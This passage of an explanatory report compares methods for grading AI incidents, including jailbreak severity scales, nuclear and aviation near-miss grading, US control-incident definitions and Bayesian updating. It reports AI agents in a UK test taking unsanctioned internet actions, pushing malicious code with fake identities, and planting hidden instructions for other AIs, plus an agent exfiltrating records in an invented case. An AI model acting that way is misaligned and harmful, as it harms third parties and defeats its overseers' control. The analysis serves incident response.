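- characterisation of the attacker
- information impact
- recoverability
- cross-sector dependency, or how much other sectors rely on the victim
- potential impact

An analyst picks an answer for each factor. Every answer has a score and every factor a weight, and the analyst multiplies the two and adds up the results. The last step rescales this weighted sum to run from 0 to 100:

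score = 100 × (sum − lowest possible sum) / (highest possible sum − lowest possible sum)

The score places the incident in one of six priority bands: baseline (split into "negligible" and "minor"), low, medium, high, severe or emergency.

Some of the factors in a combined score describe harm, while others describe the attacker or what could still happen. If investigators learn that a well-resourced foreign state was behind an attack they had blamed on an amateur, the score can rise even though the damage hasn't changed. This is useful for triage, but it means the score doesn't measure harm alone.

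In a weighted sum, low scores can also offset a high one. With eight equal weights, an incident with the worst possible answer on one factor and the mildest on the other seven would score 12.5 out of 100. Designers can reduce this problem for the factors they think matter most by giving them more weight, but Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) objects that scores and weights in scoring methods generally can be highly subjective. A total such as 63 out of 100 looks precise, but its inputs are ordinal answers that somebody turned into numbers.

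### Letting the worst category decide

A scale can prevent low grades in some categories from offsetting a high grade in another by using the highest grade as the overall grade. US federal agencies classify their computer systems this way. They rate the damage from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high, and the system gets the highest of the three ratings. The MIT survey used the same rule, with an instruction to choose the highest applicable level of harm.

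The rule suits ordinal scales because finding the highest of several levels requires knowing only their order. But it also assumes that level 4 for privacy is about as bad as level 4 for physical harm, which is doubtful for the reasons given in the previous section.

It can also change which of two incidents ranks as worse. Suppose one incident has levels 4, 1, 1 and 1 in four categories, and another has 3, 3, 3 and 1. An equally weighted average ranks the second higher (2.5 against 1.75). The worst-category rule ranks the first higher because it counts only the highest level and ignores that the second incident reached level 3 in three categories. The Grok images would stay at level 3 under this rule no matter how many categories reached that level.

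Rating errors also tend to raise the overall grade. Suppose an incident is really at level 1 in all 13 of the tracker's categories, and a rater has a 5% chance of grading each one too high. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one category is too high is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. One such error is enough to raise the overall grade, while a rating that is too low can lower it only if it affects the worst category. So the rule causes premature alarm more often than false reassurance, and adding categories makes this worse. A second rater could catch most of these errors by checking only the category that decided the grade.

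### One factor as a gate

Sometimes the other factors are irrelevant without one particular factor, as with *jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting an AI model that gets round its safeguards, and someone who finds one has to tell the developer how serious it is.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, scores a technique out of 10 using a weighted sum. The weights are 0.25 for the share of vendors affected, 0.15 for the share of models affected, 0.3 for the share of subjects the technique works on and 0.3 for the fidelity of the output. In its worked example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. The weighted values are 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, which add up to 0.695, so the technique scores 6.95.

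If the fidelity were zero, the same technique would still score about 4.55, so a widely applicable jailbreak with worthless output would be rated near the middle of the scale.

Jailbreak grading became a political matter in June 2026. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its highly cyber-capable Mythos model, and US officials soon received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from accessing the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. After restoring access, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July, saying that developers and governments had no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

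The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
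- *Breadth* is how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

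The rater adds up the four scores, and the sum determines the initial level. Because the levels are roughly logarithmic, adding them approximates multiplying the underlying quantities, much like adding band numbers in a matrix. Unlike a sum, however, a product is zero whenever one factor is zero. The draft applies this rule only to capability gain. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public, versatile and easy to use. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for software flaws, has a similar rule. Version 3.1 adds a score for impact to a score for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, but the total is zero if the impact is zero.

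Raters may also raise the initial CJS level, but never lower it. They may raise it if they think the rubric understates the real risk, for instance because the jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes much worse in combination with other open findings. This stops a developer with an interest in a low grade from arguing one down after the scoring, but it also means that overestimates can't be corrected, so some alarms will be premature. A developer could still influence the four scores themselves, and may be tempted to do so by keeping a jailbreak confidential, because it scores lower until someone publishes it.

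### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, followed in November 2026 with version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum wants it to become a standard across vendors. It has four components, each with a score from 0 to 3. The first two in this table make up severity, and the other two make up likelihood:

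| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated task with little effort |
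| Ease of discovery | Requires very heavy computing costs, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores to reach a final rating from low to critical. The likelihood score describes how easily someone could find and use the technique. It is not a probability, and it doesn't account for how many people want to use the technique.

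A jailbreak's capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for its grade. The maximum lowers the grade of a jailbreak with a gain of 0 and a 3 on everything else, whose scores add up to 9 out of 12 although it gives an attacker nothing new. The minimum raises the grade of one with a gain of 3 and zeros elsewhere, whose scores add up to only 3 although it makes the model about as capable as one with no safeguards. In the CJS draft, by contrast, a narrow jailbreak with a very high gain may start at a low level, and raters have to use their judgement to raise it.

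Tom's Hardware calls the two proposals strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Baselines that move

Both frameworks measure capability gain against the tools available at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. The example assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw that month, so a jailbroken model that found it would have provided a large capability gain. A jailbroken model that finds the same flaw today provides no gain, because every scanner detects it, and the level drops to CJS-0.

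This doesn't conflict with the rule that a level can't fall below its initial score, since these are separate assessments made at different dates. But it adds a third reason a published grade might change, besides new evidence about the event and a new version of the scale. The facts about the jailbreak and the wording of the rubric stay the same, while similar capabilities become available elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware, a zero likely won't mean the same thing in 2028 as it does in 2026.

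A moving baseline is a good practical way to measure how much worse off defenders are because of a jailbreak. With a fixed baseline, developers would eventually fill the top level with techniques that add nothing to what a free tool can do. But grades measured against a moving baseline can fall because dangerous tools have become common, so falling grades don't mean that attackers have become less dangerous.

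Suppose ten companies release models that are equally good at writing attack software, and someone jailbreaks all ten. Each jailbreak offers attackers no gain over the other nine, so each could get a zero, even though attackers now have ten such tools where they once had none. The first jailbreak would have got a high grade only if someone had scored it before the others appeared. The Forum partly allows for this by stressing that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless and that companies should still deal with it through their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings, but a reader who sees only the zero won't know that.

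Cybersecurity handles a related problem with separate numbers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft with CVSS, EPSS and SSVC. CVSS has a base score for the lasting properties of a flaw and separate metrics for things that change, such as whether attackers have working code. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and its maintainers update it daily. In SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, an analyst answers a few questions in a decision tree, and each path leads to an action, such as "track" or "act", without adding up scores. The designers must choose an action for every combination of answers, which is more work than choosing weights but makes unexpected results less likely.

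A jailbreak record could use the first of these ideas by giving two grades. One would be a fixed grade for what the jailbroken model can do. The other would be a dated grade for how much that adds to existing tools, listing the tools the rater compared it with. In the Log4Shell example, the first grade would be the same today as in 2021, but the second would have fallen to zero.

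## How events that caused no harm are graded

A jailbreak can get a high grade before anyone has used it, because the grade describes what the technique makes possible. Scales for events usually grade the harm that occurred, which makes a near miss look trivial. Suppose that in the invented case the agent did try to send 5,000 customer records to the outside server, and the transfer failed only because that server was down for maintenance. Anchors for realised harm put this event at level 1 in every category, the same level as an agent giving a customer the wrong opening hours. A company that sorts its reports by this grade will put both at the bottom.

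Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. It has covered potential as well as actual consequences from the start. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains that the vast majority of events are failures of equipment or procedures, many of them without actual consequences. If raters considered only actual consequences, they would put all the events without any at Level 0, and nobody could use the scale to tell a faulty pump from a near-disaster.

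### How INES works

INES has seven levels, plus a Level 0 for events without safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents (anomaly, incident, serious incident), and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, from "accident with local consequences" to "major accident". The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated Level 7, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island Level 5, and an event that kills one person through radiation Level 4.

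A rater checks each event against three criteria and gives it the highest level that any of them produces:

- *People and the environment* covers radiation doses and releases of radioactive material.
- *Radiological barriers and controls* covers damage inside a large facility, such as a melted reactor core whose radioactive material stays within the containment.
- *Defence in depth* covers events in which some safeguards failed but others prevented any consequences.

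Even under the criterion for people and the environment, the rater grades Levels 4 to 7 by the quantity of radioactive material released, converted to an equivalent quantity of iodine-131, and not by the doses people received. A quick evacuation can keep doses small after a serious accident, and a grade based on doses would then understate how serious it was. Similarly, the number of records that left a company in a data breach is a better guide to how badly its controls failed than the amount of fraud that followed, because banks may have cancelled the affected cards in time.

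Most no-harm events get their grade from defence in depth. At a research reactor, a fuel plant or a reactor that is shut down, the rater needs to know two things: how bad an accident in this kind of operation could be if every safeguard failed, and how many independent safeguards, or *safety layers*, still stood between the event and that accident. A table then gives the basic rating:

| Safety layers left | Worst possible accident is Level 5–7 | Worst possible accident is Level 3–4 | Worst possible accident is Level 1–2 |
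| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Operating power reactors have their own tables, which also account for how often engineers expect the kind of fault that would require the safeguards. None of these events can be rated above Level 3, because they only made an accident more likely. Events in operations that could never cause a major accident are capped lower, at Level 2 or Level 1.

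The grade depends heavily on what counts as a layer. The IAEA expects a layer to fail about once in every hundred times it is needed. Two alarms that work through a single interlock (a device that blocks a dangerous action) count as one layer, because a fault in the interlock disables both. Two pumps that can each do the whole job count as two layers, unless they share a support system that has no backup. If operators have far more time than they need to correct a fault, that time also counts as a highly reliable layer.

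The IAEA doesn't calculate probabilities here, but a rough calculation shows where the Level 3 cap matters. With one safety layer left, the chance of an accident was about 1 in 100. On a scale with tenfold steps, a 1-in-100 chance of a Level 5 accident has the same expected severity as a certain Level 3 event, the grade in the table. A 1-in-100 chance of a Level 7 accident would correspond to Level 5, but it also gets Level 3. An event with no layers left, where only luck prevented the accident, gets Level 3 too. The cap reserves the accident levels for events with actual consequences, but it gives the worst near-misses the same grade as less serious ones.

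Raters can add one level, within the cap, if the event reveals inadequate procedures, a poor safety culture or a shared cause that could disable several safeguards. In one of the manual's examples, an overvoltage cut the power to two of a reactor's four sets of safety equipment. The other two were more than enough to keep the core covered, so the basic rating was Level 1. The final rating was Level 2 because the same overvoltage could easily have disabled all four. In another example, a fire blacked out a whole plant, and the staff fed water to the steam generators with diesel fire pumps, which are not a normal safety system. The event had no actual consequences but was rated Level 3 because any one of several further failures could have led to an accident.

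AI safeguards can also fail from a shared cause. A company may use a second model to watch its agents, but if the monitor and the agents run on versions of the same model, one flaw may affect both, so a careful rater would not count them as two layers of protection.

INES also has a rule for weaknesses that have not yet caused a failure, such as a crack in a pipe. The rater grades the event as if the pipe had broken, then lowers the grade depending on how likely the break was. This rule would fit the version of the invented case in which the agent only downloaded a public package. A rater would start from the grade for an attempted theft and lower it, because the agent had the means to take the records but never tried.

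The IAEA excludes malicious acts from INES and warns against using the scale to decide on emergency action or to compare the safety of countries. During an accident, the provisional level is likely to reflect what has happened so far rather than the release that could follow, so it can start low and rise, as Fukushima's did in 2011.

### Two questions from aviation

The ARMS Working Group (2008), which was developing risk assessment methods for airlines, gave a made-up example in which an aircraft with 110 passengers almost ran off the end of the runway because a maintenance error had weakened its brakes. Anyone who rates the severity of this event has to decide, in the group's words, "Severity of what?" The rating could be based on the actual outcome, which was only a few blown tyres. It could also be based on the most likely accident, an overrun with some injuries and few deaths, if any,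 or on the worst case, in which everyone on board would have died.

The group's answer was Event Risk Classification, the first step in the ARMS Working Group's *The ARMS Methodology for Operational Risk Assessment in Aviation Organisations*. Safety staff use it when a report arrives, to decide how urgent the event is and whether it needs further investigation. They ask two questions:

- If the event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible accident have been?
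- How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

Users of this method assess the most credible accident, whereas users of a classic five-by-five risk matrix typically assess the worst outcome, according to guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2024). For the near-overrun, the most credible accident would cause a few deaths at most, not 110. The two answers together give one of 13 risk values, which fall into green, yellow and red bands.

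The rater ignores how often brakes fail because, according to ICAO slides on the method, the classification measures the risk in this one event, not the risk from all similar events. The rater takes the brake failure as given and judges only what could still have prevented an overrun. This removes one of the hardest estimates in an ordinary risk matrix. An analyst can also add up the values of an airline's events over a year to see how much risk it ran, which is more informative than the number of reports. The sum is meaningful only if the values are roughly proportional to risk.

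The European Union has written a similar method into law. *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, sets out how to score an event for severity and probability and combine the two in a matrix. For severity, the rater picks the most likely type of accident that the event could have turned into, then a category of potential loss of life. The ARMS group had asked whether the rater in its example should imagine a bigger aircraft with more people on board. The European scheme settles this by basing the loss-of-life category partly on the size of the aircraft, so the same brake fault can be rated more severe on an airliner than on a two-seater.

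These questions also apply to the agent whose transfer failed. If the server had been running, the most credible outcome would have been 5,000 customers' records leaving the company's control, which is level 3 for privacy in the MIT anchors. A criminal might then have found the records and emptied customers' accounts, but only if several more things had gone wrong. No barrier remained to stop the transfer, because the server was down only by chance.

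Suppose instead that a firewall rule against all unapproved addresses had blocked the transfer. The most credible accident is the same, but the barrier is much stronger. A scale for realised harm rates both versions level 1, but the company should investigate the first at once, while the second can wait until someone has checked that the rule also covers the other agents.

### Control incidents in the US guidance

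Three US agencies have defined AI agent incidents by loss of control, whether or not any harm was close. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies write "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to the news site MeriTalk.

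According to the National Law Review, a *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These are the explicit or implicit rules that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A *control near-miss* is an event in which a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not occur.

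Neither definition mentions harm. A near-miss here means that the operator nearly lost control, so an agent can cause a full control incident without hurting anybody. By contrast, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), an earlier set of NIST slides for a workshop in May, separated attacks on AI systems from "AI-induced incidents", in which the use or failure of a system caused harm. MeriTalk reports that NIST is also considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

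A control incident is hard to distinguish from a control near-miss when a safeguard works. Even if the firewall stopped the agent's transfer, the agent had still broken an implicit rule against sending customer records to strangers. Teams could reasonably disagree about whether to report this as an incident or a near-miss. They can also disagree about which actions are "significant".

The definitions also don't rank events. The National Law Review lists severity scoring among the recommended preparations but describes no levels or thresholds. By that account, each company still has to choose its own scale, so a "3" at one may not match a "3" at another. The agencies also ask organisations to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with centres at NIST and the NSA, which would have to compare events that companies may have rated on different scales.

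The most disputed word is "uninstructed". The Vanguard USA reports that it means neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection), the result is not a control incident. This distinction makes sense because after an attack the company needs to protect its agent better, while an agent that left its task unprompted may do so again without an attacker.

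In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. Applying the exclusion also requires knowledge that responders often lack at the start. In the invented case, the company can't tell until Friday whether its agent contacted the server unprompted or obeyed a planted instruction. Sometimes nobody notices the event for weeks. The article cites Anthropic's disclosure that a fabricated tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

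A team can avoid most of this trouble by grading what the agent did and how close it came to causing harm, and recording the cause as unknown for now. The team can assign this first grade before it knows the cause, which will determine the repair.

### The UK institute's cyber test

These methods give very different results for a no-harm event at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a blog post that Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it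 only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances.

To measure the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their test environment. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the outcome entirely unsurprising under those conditions, but AISI had not anticipated how far the agents would go. It is also unsure how well the agents understood that the people were real, and it can't say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

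The number of actions is a poor guide to severity here, because most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The number of runs is a little more useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). These figures apply only to this exercise, whose task was hard and sometimes misconfigured.

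The methods would grade the attempt on the open-source project roughly as follows:

| Method | What decides the grade | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realised harm, by the MIT anchors | Damage done | Level 1 |
| OECD's terms | Whether serious harm was plausible | Hazard or serious hazard |
| INES defence in depth, adapted to AI | Worst possible accident and layers left | Level 2 or 3 |
| Aviation's event risk classification, adapted to AI | Most credible accident and remaining barriers | Probably yellow or red |
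| US guidance | Uninstructed actions and broken controls | Control incident, with no level |

The INES rating depends on how many layers of protection are counted. The filters were off, the agents had open internet access, and AISI had no dedicated real-time monitor for the runs. Its general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after the agents became active. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's own systems but did not protect a third party's software project, so they don't count as a layer here.

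That leaves the maintainer and any users careful enough to inspect the code. A person whom an agent is trying to deceive may well fail more than once in a hundred times. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier. With one layer or none, the INES table gives Level 3 if the worst possible accident is major and Level 2 if it is moderate. This case leans towards Level 3 because INES judges the worst accident by the kind of operation, so a rater would consider everything that capable agents with open internet access could do, not just this one attempt.

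An aviation rater would look for the most credible accident, which here is that the maintainer accepts the code and some of the project's users install it before anyone notices. That outcome is less severe than a worldwide compromise, but the remaining barriers are just as weak. The rater could also grade the 19 actions separately and add up the values, so that this attempt would count for more than a minor action.

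Under the US definitions, which the agencies published after the test, the attempt looks like a control incident, not a near-miss. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, but the definition includes implicit rules, and AISI describes the actions as outside the scope of the test. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding the intended scope. An operator might argue that this amounted to an instruction, but that argument would not cover the runs in which the agent behaved this way despite having what it needed to solve the task as intended.

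Excluding adversarial sources could also split one chain of events in two. One of AISI's agents tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. If another company's coding assistant had obeyed them, that company would have suffered an attack but had no control incident to report, even though the chain began with an AISI agent that no one had instructed to do this.

### Triggers that act before harm

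Some organisations have *pre-harm triggers*, rules that require a response to a certain kind of event before it is graded, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The International Health Regulations are a well-known precedent from public health. They require a country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus or human influenza of a new subtype. If officials waited to see how many people fell ill, the disease might spread too far to contain. Whether to declare an international emergency is a separate decision.

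The IAEA encourages countries to share any event rated Level 2 or above on INES with other countries, within 24 hours if possible. An event without consequences can be rated Level 2 or 3 under the defence-in-depth criterion, so a near-miss can be enough to prompt a report. The IAEA keeps the scale separate from emergency decisions, so a rating does not trigger an evacuation.

A list for AI could name behaviours instead of diseases. An agent might trigger a report by copying its own model to another machine, interfering with the systems that monitor it or deceiving people outside a test. The US guidance already singles out model copying as a channel that operators should watch closely. Gomez and colleagues' rule on loss of developer control also applies before any harm occurs.

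These rules are quick because nobody has to estimate harm first. But two engineers may disagree about whether an agent deceived anyone, whereas a laboratory can test for a new influenza virus. A broad list of triggers would also produce many trivial reports, and recipients may stop reading them carefully. It therefore seems sensible to meet an uncertain trigger with a response that takes little effort, such as telling other operators of the same agent to check their logs, and to ask for more evidence before shutting systems down.

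### Is potential harm too speculative?

All these methods are open to the objection that a rater with enough imagination can imagine a way for any fault to end in catastrophe. ICAO concedes in another set of slides that judging barriers is still somewhat subjective, and suggests that raters can reduce this by learning which barriers exist in typical scenarios. It also helps to ask for the most credible accident instead of the worst one, and to use a cap like the one in INES.

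The objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear power, where the quantity of radioactive material limits the worst accident. A small research reactor can't cause a Level 5 accident even if every safeguard fails. An AI agent has no such physical limit. Its worst case depends on its access and its capabilities, and capabilities change with each new model. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

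Safeguards are also harder to rate when an agent tests them repeatedly. AISI's agent kept searching for a route to its goal, unlike a physical hazard such as ice blocking a reactor's water intake. Suppose a safeguard fails once in a hundred attempts, the standard for an INES layer, and an agent makes 69 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^69, or about 50%. Real attempts are not independent, and a failed one may alert someone, but a safeguard that has worked once may still be much weaker than a nuclear safety layer. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Raters therefore can't assume the long delays that INES sometimes counts as a layer.

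These are reasons to treat a grade for potential harm as uncertain, but leaving it out would treat luck as a safeguard. A team can make the grade easier to challenge by writing its assumptions next to it. For the AISI case, the entry might read "harm established: level 1; most credible accident: some users install malicious code; remaining barrier: one human reviewer". Someone who thinks the grade is too high can then argue that the project has two reviewers, or that hardly anyone uses the project.

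The team can test some of these assumptions too. According to the National Law Review, the US guidance suggests replaying an incident to verify that strengthened controls would have caught it. A team could also replay the incident many times in an isolated copy of the system with the old controls, and count how often those controls work.

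## How a grade should change with new evidence

A team can get new evidence about an incident by replaying it in an isolated copy of the system. Recovered logs and messages from outsiders also provide evidence, sometimes weeks later. The team can first update the probability that a particular account of the incident is true, then check whether the new probability calls for a different response.

### Updating the probability

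In a variant of the invented case, the security team mainly worries that the agent broke into the outside server. In the company's experience, about one in fifty unexplained connections turns out to be a break-in, so on Monday the team starts from a *prior* (an initial probability) of 2%. Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

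The *odds* are the probability that the agent broke in divided by the probability that it did not. A probability of 2% gives odds of 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the agent broke in, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent did not. The team turns odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

Three reports arrive during the week:

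- On Tuesday, the network log shows a burst of short connections that looks like password guessing. The team expects this in 50% of break-ins and 5% of innocent connections, so the ratio is 10.
- On Wednesday, the server's owner reports suspicious activity that night. The team expects such a report in 40% of break-ins and 5% of innocent cases, a ratio of 8.
- On Friday, the agent's recovered logs show a download of a public package and nothing else. The team expects such clean logs in 80% of innocent cases but only 4% of break-ins, because the agent would have had to hide what it did. The ratio is 1/20.

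| Day | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of a break-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | – | 0.020 | 2% |
| Tuesday | 10 | 0.204 | 17% |
| Wednesday | 8 | 1.63 | 62% |
| Friday | 1/20 | 0.082 | 7.5% |

Friday's logs are the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, but the probability still ends the week above its initial 2%. The odds are four times as high as they were at the start, since 10 × 8 / 20 = 4.

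Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes the earlier reports into account. The owner may have noticed only the same password guessing. In that case, the team should have expected the owner's report whether or not the agent got in. The ratio is then close to 1, and the probability on Wednesday is still about 17%. It is easy to make the same mistake with news coverage by counting ten articles based on one company statement as ten pieces of evidence instead of one.

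The ratios are also estimates. If every report were half as strong as the team thinks, with ratios of 5, 4 and 1/10, the probabilities would be 9%, 29% and 4%.

### When a probability justifies a response

The *cost-loss rule* compares the cost of acting, C, with the loss that acting would avoid if the break-in were real, L. If the probability of a break-in is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, while acting costs C whether or not there was a break-in. The company should therefore act when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

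p > C / L

Suppose escalating means taking all the company's agents offline and calling in outside investigators. The first day costs $20,000 and avoids $200,000 of further damage if the agent did break in. The threshold is therefore 20,000 / 200,000, or 10%, so the team should not escalate on Monday, when the probability of a break-in is 2%, but should on Tuesday, when it is 17%.

Each possible action has its own threshold. Copying the logs before the system overwrites them might cost $100 and avoid a $50,000 loss if the break-in were real. The threshold for copying them is therefore 0.2%, so the team should do it on Monday. The rule is less useful for extreme losses. If the possible damage were $2 billion, the threshold for taking the agents offline would fall to 0.001%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a break-in that precisely.

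The rule also compares acting now with never acting, which leaves out the option of waiting. If the server's owner will answer within the hour and little more can go wrong before then, the team may do better to wait even though the probability is above the threshold.

### Separate thresholds for raising and lowering

If the team uses 10% as the threshold for both escalating and standing down, the grade will keep changing while the probability hovers around 10%. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 raises the probability from 9% to 11%, and one with a ratio of 0.8 lowers it back to 9%. Each change takes staff time, and other companies that follow the grade have to react too.

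These switching costs are a reason to set the threshold for lowering a grade below the threshold for raising it. Suppose the $20,000 consists of $15,000 for a day offline and $5,000 for the switch, and switching back costs another $5,000. A team that looks one day ahead should escalate when the expected loss exceeds $20,000, which means a probability above 10%. Once the agents are offline, another day offline costs $15,000, while standing down costs $5,000 plus the expected loss. Standing down is cheaper only when the expected loss is under $10,000, which means a probability below 5%.

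With these thresholds, the grade goes up on Tuesday and stays up on Friday, because 7.5% is not low enough to lower the grade. One more reassuring report would be enough to lower it if that report were at least 1.6 times as likely without a break-in as with one.

The gap between the thresholds should be smaller if the team expects a new grade to last. If the team expects it to last ten days, the switching cost averages $500 a day, and the same calculation gives thresholds of 7.75% and 7.25%.

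A gap between the thresholds also has drawbacks. It keeps the agents offline in some cases where a team seeing all the evidence for the first time would leave them running. It also makes the grade depend on the order in which evidence arrives. If the clean logs had come first, then the password guessing, then the owner's report, the probabilities would have been 0.1%, 1% and 7.5%. The team would have had the same evidence on Friday but would never have escalated. Two companies can therefore know the same facts and publish different grades, which will confuse readers unless the companies also publish the probability and both thresholds.

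### Why a good forecast has no predictable drift

A team's probabilities are *calibrated* if the things it calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. If the team also uses all the evidence it has, its probability today should equal the average of the probabilities it might hold later, weighted by how likely it is to hold each one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

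The property can be checked on Tuesday evening, when the probability is 17% and the team is waiting to hear from the server's owner. The owner has an 11% chance of reporting suspicious activity, which would raise the probability to 62%, and an 89% chance of reporting nothing unusual, which would lower it to 11.4%. The weighted average is 0.11 × 62% + 0.89 × 11.4%, or 17%. The figure will probably fall, but the less likely rise would be much larger, so the average stays the same.

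A likely rise in a probability is therefore no reason to raise it today. For example, if a probability of 2% has a 95% chance of rising to 2.1% tomorrow and a 5% chance of falling to 0.1%, its expected value tomorrow is still 2%.

If a team publishes 8% but expects its estimate to average 20% once the owner replies, it already believes 20% and should publish that. Teams may hold back because they want confirmation first, or because a low figure causes less trouble today. Either way, readers get a number that the team doesn't believe.

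An organisation can test this against its past grades. If an incident starts at a calibrated probability of 2%, the chance that its probability ever reaches 10% is at most one in five (2% divided by 10%). If the chance were higher, the cases that reached 10% would be enough on their own to bring the average above 2%. An organisation whose 2% cases reach 10% half the time is setting their starting probability too low.

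A grade can tend to move in one direction even when the probability behind it doesn't. Suppose the probability of an incident is 9%, and the next report is equally likely to move it to 7% or 11%. The average is still 9%, but the grade is already at its lowest, so it can only stay there or rise. After an escalation, the grade usually tends to fall. On Tuesday the probability of a break-in is 17%, so the company will probably end up lowering the grade. That wouldn't prove that the escalation was wrong.

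### What to publish beside the grade

A team may report a probability of 17% when it is about to read logs that will settle the question, or when somebody has deleted the logs and no one will ever have a better estimate. Readers need to know which, because in the first case they can reasonably wait a day.

On Friday, the company could publish an entry like this: "This incident has been escalated since Tuesday. The chance of a break-in is 7.5% (plausible range 4–14%). We will stand down if it falls below 5%. The next review is on Monday, or when the server's owner sends a copy of the disk." The lower end of the range is the estimate if all three reports are half as strong as the team thinks, and the upper end is the estimate if only Friday's logs are.

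The review date keeps a provisional grade from becoming permanent through neglect. The team should review the grade earlier if new evidence could take the probability across a threshold, or if another organisation publishes a different grade for the same event. Missing evidence can also justify an earlier review. If the owner promised an answer by Thursday and hasn't replied, the silence is itself evidence, though perhaps weak, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

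The company should also keep old grades on the page, with their dates and reasons. Otherwise nobody can check how well calibrated its grades are or judge a past decision by what the team knew at the time.

### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have long used grades that change like this. The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999 to help astronomers tell the public about possible asteroid impacts. It combines the probability and energy of a collision into one level from 0 to 10. In NASA's version, level 1 covers routine discoveries, and level 3 begins at a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions with a probability above 99%, which the scale classes as certain.

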